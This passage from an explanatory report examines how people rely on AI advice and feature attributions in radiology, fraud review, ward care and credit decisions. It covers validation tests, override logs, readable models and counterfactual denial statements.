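| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Deciding first made the radiologists a little less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. It took no extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who had committed to an answer rarely changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, and about 5% of those where they and the AI disagreed.

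Other studies found the same trade-off. Kokje's experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) found that delaying the AI's advice made people less likely to follow it when it was wrong, but also when it was right. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI help with diagnosis, found that clinicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they consulted it after their own assessment and 85% when they consulted it first. The two groups with AI did not differ significantly overall, but clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so any delay that made clinicians rely on it less was likely to lower their accuracy.

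An explanation that compares the user's own answer with the AI's may be persuasive enough to undo the benefit of deciding first. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that people who saw such a comparison after answering followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw an ordinary explanation.

Whether an analyst should decide before seeing the model's advice depends on how often that advice is right. In the veterinary study, seeing the AI first gained about 2 points when it was right and lost about 4 when it was wrong, so it would help overall only if the AI were right more than two thirds of the time. Fraud alerts are usually right far less often than that. In the second retailer experiment, only 15% of the payments in the review band were fraudulent. The two-thirds threshold is only a rough guide, because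 the differences are small compared with their margins of error and the study concerned X-rays without feature attributions. A fraud analyst also can't decide fully independently, because she knows from the alert that the model flagged the payment. The bank can still hide the exact score and the attribution bars until she has looked at the payment and clicked "risk" or "no risk".

### Following up a fraud lead

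After opening the explanation, the analyst can use each named feature as a lead. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people are more willing to check an explanation when checking it is much easier than doing the whole task themselves. "New phone" is easy to check because one call may settle it, but checking a list of forty weak signals is not much easier than reviewing the whole case.

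The check has to use evidence that the model hasn't already used. If the analyst opens the device log and sees a new phone, she has only confirmed the model's input. For the £1,900 payment, useful checks might be:

| Named feature | Innocent explanation | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| New phone (raises the score) | The customer bought one | Call the number the bank held before the phone changed |
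| New payee (raises the score) | First payment to a builder | Ask for the invoice; look for other customers' reports about the payee |
| Ten years with the bank (lowers the score) | None needed | Confirm that the customer, and not someone using her account, made the payment |

The last row is easy to overlook, but a feature that lowers the fraud score also needs checking, because a thief who takes over an old account inherits its history. Calling the customer does not always settle the matter, since a fraudster may have coached them to lie to the bank. This procedure is based on how fraud works, and the experiments with fraud analysts did not test it.

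They did not establish when to escalate a case either, but the costs from the second retailer experiment allow an estimate. A missed fraud costs three times the payment, and a wrong block costs 0.8 times the payment. Suppose a senior analyst needs ten minutes, at $40 an hour, and corrects half of the first analyst's mistakes. Escalating a $100 payment is then worthwhile if the chance of fraud is between about 4% and 83%, but escalating a $20 payment never is. Most $100 payments in a review queue would probably qualify, so a team with little senior time would have to save it for larger payments.

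An analyst's confidence is a poor reason to escalate a case, because explanations made analysts more confident without making them more accurate. A contradiction between two independent sources would be a better reason. When she hands the case over, she should present the evidence before her verdict, so that the verdict doesn't anchor her senior colleague.

### At the bedside

A measurement can predict danger without being a good target for treatment. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a large trial of this practice, two of the drugs suppressed the beats, but results published in 1991 showed that 63 of 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. A risk model could have correctly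 ranked extra heartbeats high, but a doctor who read the ranking as advice on treatment would have harmed patients.

For the man recovering from bowel surgery, a raised lactate at the top of the list of attributions is a reason to look for the cause, such as a leak in his bowel. Doctors treat some measurements directly, such as dangerously low blood pressure. They do so based on evidence from trials and physiology, and a large attribution doesn't strengthen that evidence.

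Sometimes the explanation conflicts with the patient's condition. The UK's Royal College of Physicians, which publishes the early warning score that NHS hospitals use, advises that concern about a patient should prompt an urgent review whatever the score. The same rule makes sense for a machine-learning model, so a nurse should call for help when a patient looks ill, even if the score is low.

The opposite conflict, an alert for a patient who looks well, needs more care. Suppose the display lists low oxygen as the main driver, but the patient is pink, comfortable and talking. The nurse can first repeat the reading, since the sensor may have slipped off his finger. If the new reading is normal, the model had bad data. If it is still low, she may have missed something, and a doctor should examine him. If the listed drivers are accurate but nobody can find a problem, the team can set a time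 to reassess him instead of dismissing the alert. Clinicians in the diagnosis trial scored lower without the AI than with it, so ignoring a model whenever it disagrees with one's first impression can also lead to errors. None of these studies tested this sequence of steps on a ward.

A nurse has no time to check whether the attribution was faithful to the model, but she can flag the case for someone else to rerun the model later.

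### What validators should check

The validator, who tests models independently of the people who build them, does that later work. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance calls for "effective challenge" by experts with enough knowledge to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. It doesn't explain how to apply this to attributions, but researchers have proposed several tests.

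A stability check repeats the calculation after a change that shouldn't matter, such as drawing a new background sample by the same rule, and counts how often the reasons in the letter change. The validator should also look at how developers prepared the data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that grouping values such as ages into ranges can make a feature look less important. A developer could use this to hide a model's reliance on age, so the validator should compare attributions before and after such changes.

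Comparing methods is useful mainly for finding cases to investigate. Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, ran LIME and SHAP on a neural network trained on FICO's home equity data. Averaged over all the test cases, the two methods shared two of their top three features. LIME's linear models also gave the same approve-or-refuse answer as the network in 1,935 of 1,973 cases (98%), but a linear model can match the network's decision for the wrong reasons.

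Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common measures of faithfulness can also disagree, ranking the same two explanations in opposite orders. They recommend choosing a measure based on what the reader is supposed to learn from the explanation. For a denial letter, a sensible measure is how much the score changes when the items named in the letter change.

Override logs can show how analysts use the advice, but the override rate alone is hard to interpret. A low rate could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses four categories that separate these possibilities:

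| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Kept | Incorrect self-reliance |

Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start don't count, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. The log must therefore include the person's decision, recorded before the advice appears. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that studies that show the advice immediately can't measure changes of mind. The log must also include the true outcome, which a lender seldom learns for people it refused.

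Only a trial can show whether the explanations themselves help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines an explanation's value as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. It suggests first running a pilot without explanations to find out what people are missing.

A trial's comparison groups determine which effects it can measure. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) reports a trial in which 167 security analysts each sorted 25 suspicious emails. A control group saw the emails in random order, a "blind" group saw them in an order chosen by the AI, and an "aware" group also saw the AI's verdicts and explanations. Comparing the last two groups separates the benefit of the verdicts and explanations from the benefit of a better order. Separating the explanations from the verdicts would take a fourth group that saw the verdicts without the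 explanations, and this is the group a bank or hospital most needs when testing attributions.

### Models that people can read directly

Analysts would not need all these checks if they could read the model directly. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should use models people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining black-box models after the fact. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a complex model everywhere would be the model itself, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also argued that readable models are often just as accurate on data with meaningful features.

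Her first argument works well against LIME, which replaces the model with a simpler one. It works less well against exact Shapley values, which summarise the model's behaviour without standing in for it. Her second argument is about facts, and the answer depends on the data and on how simple the readable model is:

| Data | Complex or unconstrained model | Readable or constrained model |
|---|---|---|
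| LendingClub loans (AUC) | Boosted trees: 0.669 | Separate curve for each feature: 0.674; logistic regression: 0.665 |
| FICO home equity (accuracy) | Neural network: 74.75% | Two rules: 72%; one rule: 70% |
| Simulated credit cards (AUC) | Neural network: 0.787 | Monotone neural network: 0.797 |

The LendingClub figures come from *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025). Its best model, an explainable boosting machine, learns a curve for each feature and adds up the results, much like the pneumonia model in which doctors could see the effect of asthma. The model did about as well with 10 of the 87 features as with all of them, and adding interactions between pairs of features improved performance by at most 0.4%. A lender that uses such a model for denial letters still has to choose a background.

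This is good evidence that a readable model can match a complex one, but only on this dataset. Schwartz and colleagues didn't tune the boosted trees extensively, and no model predicted default well, so there may have been little for a complex model to find. The applicant's FICO score was the most important feature in two of their three rankings. That score comes from another company's model, so its curve doesn't show a lender why an applicant's score was low.

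Critics of Rudin's position can point to the home equity data, where the neural network made about 28 fewer mistakes per 1,000 applicants than the two rules. Davis and colleagues also report that the network beat a readable model that Rudin had helped design for the same data. Two rules are an extreme case, though, and lenders don't have to use a model that simple. Another criticism is that readable models don't necessarily make people better at supervising them. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments on predicting apartment prices in which people who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to read.

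Monotonic constraints are a compromise. Nair and colleagues required predicted risk to move in only one direction for six of their ten inputs, such as late payments and inquiries. This lowered the AUC slightly on the training data, from 0.810 to 0.807, but raised it on new data. With only 5,000 test cases the gain could be chance, and simulated data may follow the expected directions more neatly than real borrowers do. Still, there was no sign that the constraints hurt performance on new data. Nair and colleagues left utilisation and average balance unconstrained, and the model's curves for both changed direction, so constraining those inputs might have lowered the AUC more. A constrained network is still too complicated to read, so the lender still needs attributions for its letters.

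### Stating what would have changed the result

A counterfactual statement doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce its accuracy. The lender searches for a small change that would have led to approval, such as "utilisation below 40%", and can confirm it by running the model once. Davis and colleagues generated several alternatives for each person, ruled out impossible combinations, and found suggestions for 99% of their test cases.

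That figure is weak evidence of how many people could follow the advice. On the same home equity data, Cheon and colleagues found many refused applicants whom no permitted change would have helped. The models differ, but much of the gap between the results probably comes from stricter limits on what applicants can change. Someone also has to choose among the alternatives, since paying down a card may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another. In the United States, such a statement can accompany the principal reasons in a denial letter but can't replace them.

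This kind of advice can also go out of date. An applicant might spend six months getting her credit utilisation down to 35%, then be refused at that level because the lender has since retrained its model. Lenders that offer such advice should say how long they will honour it.
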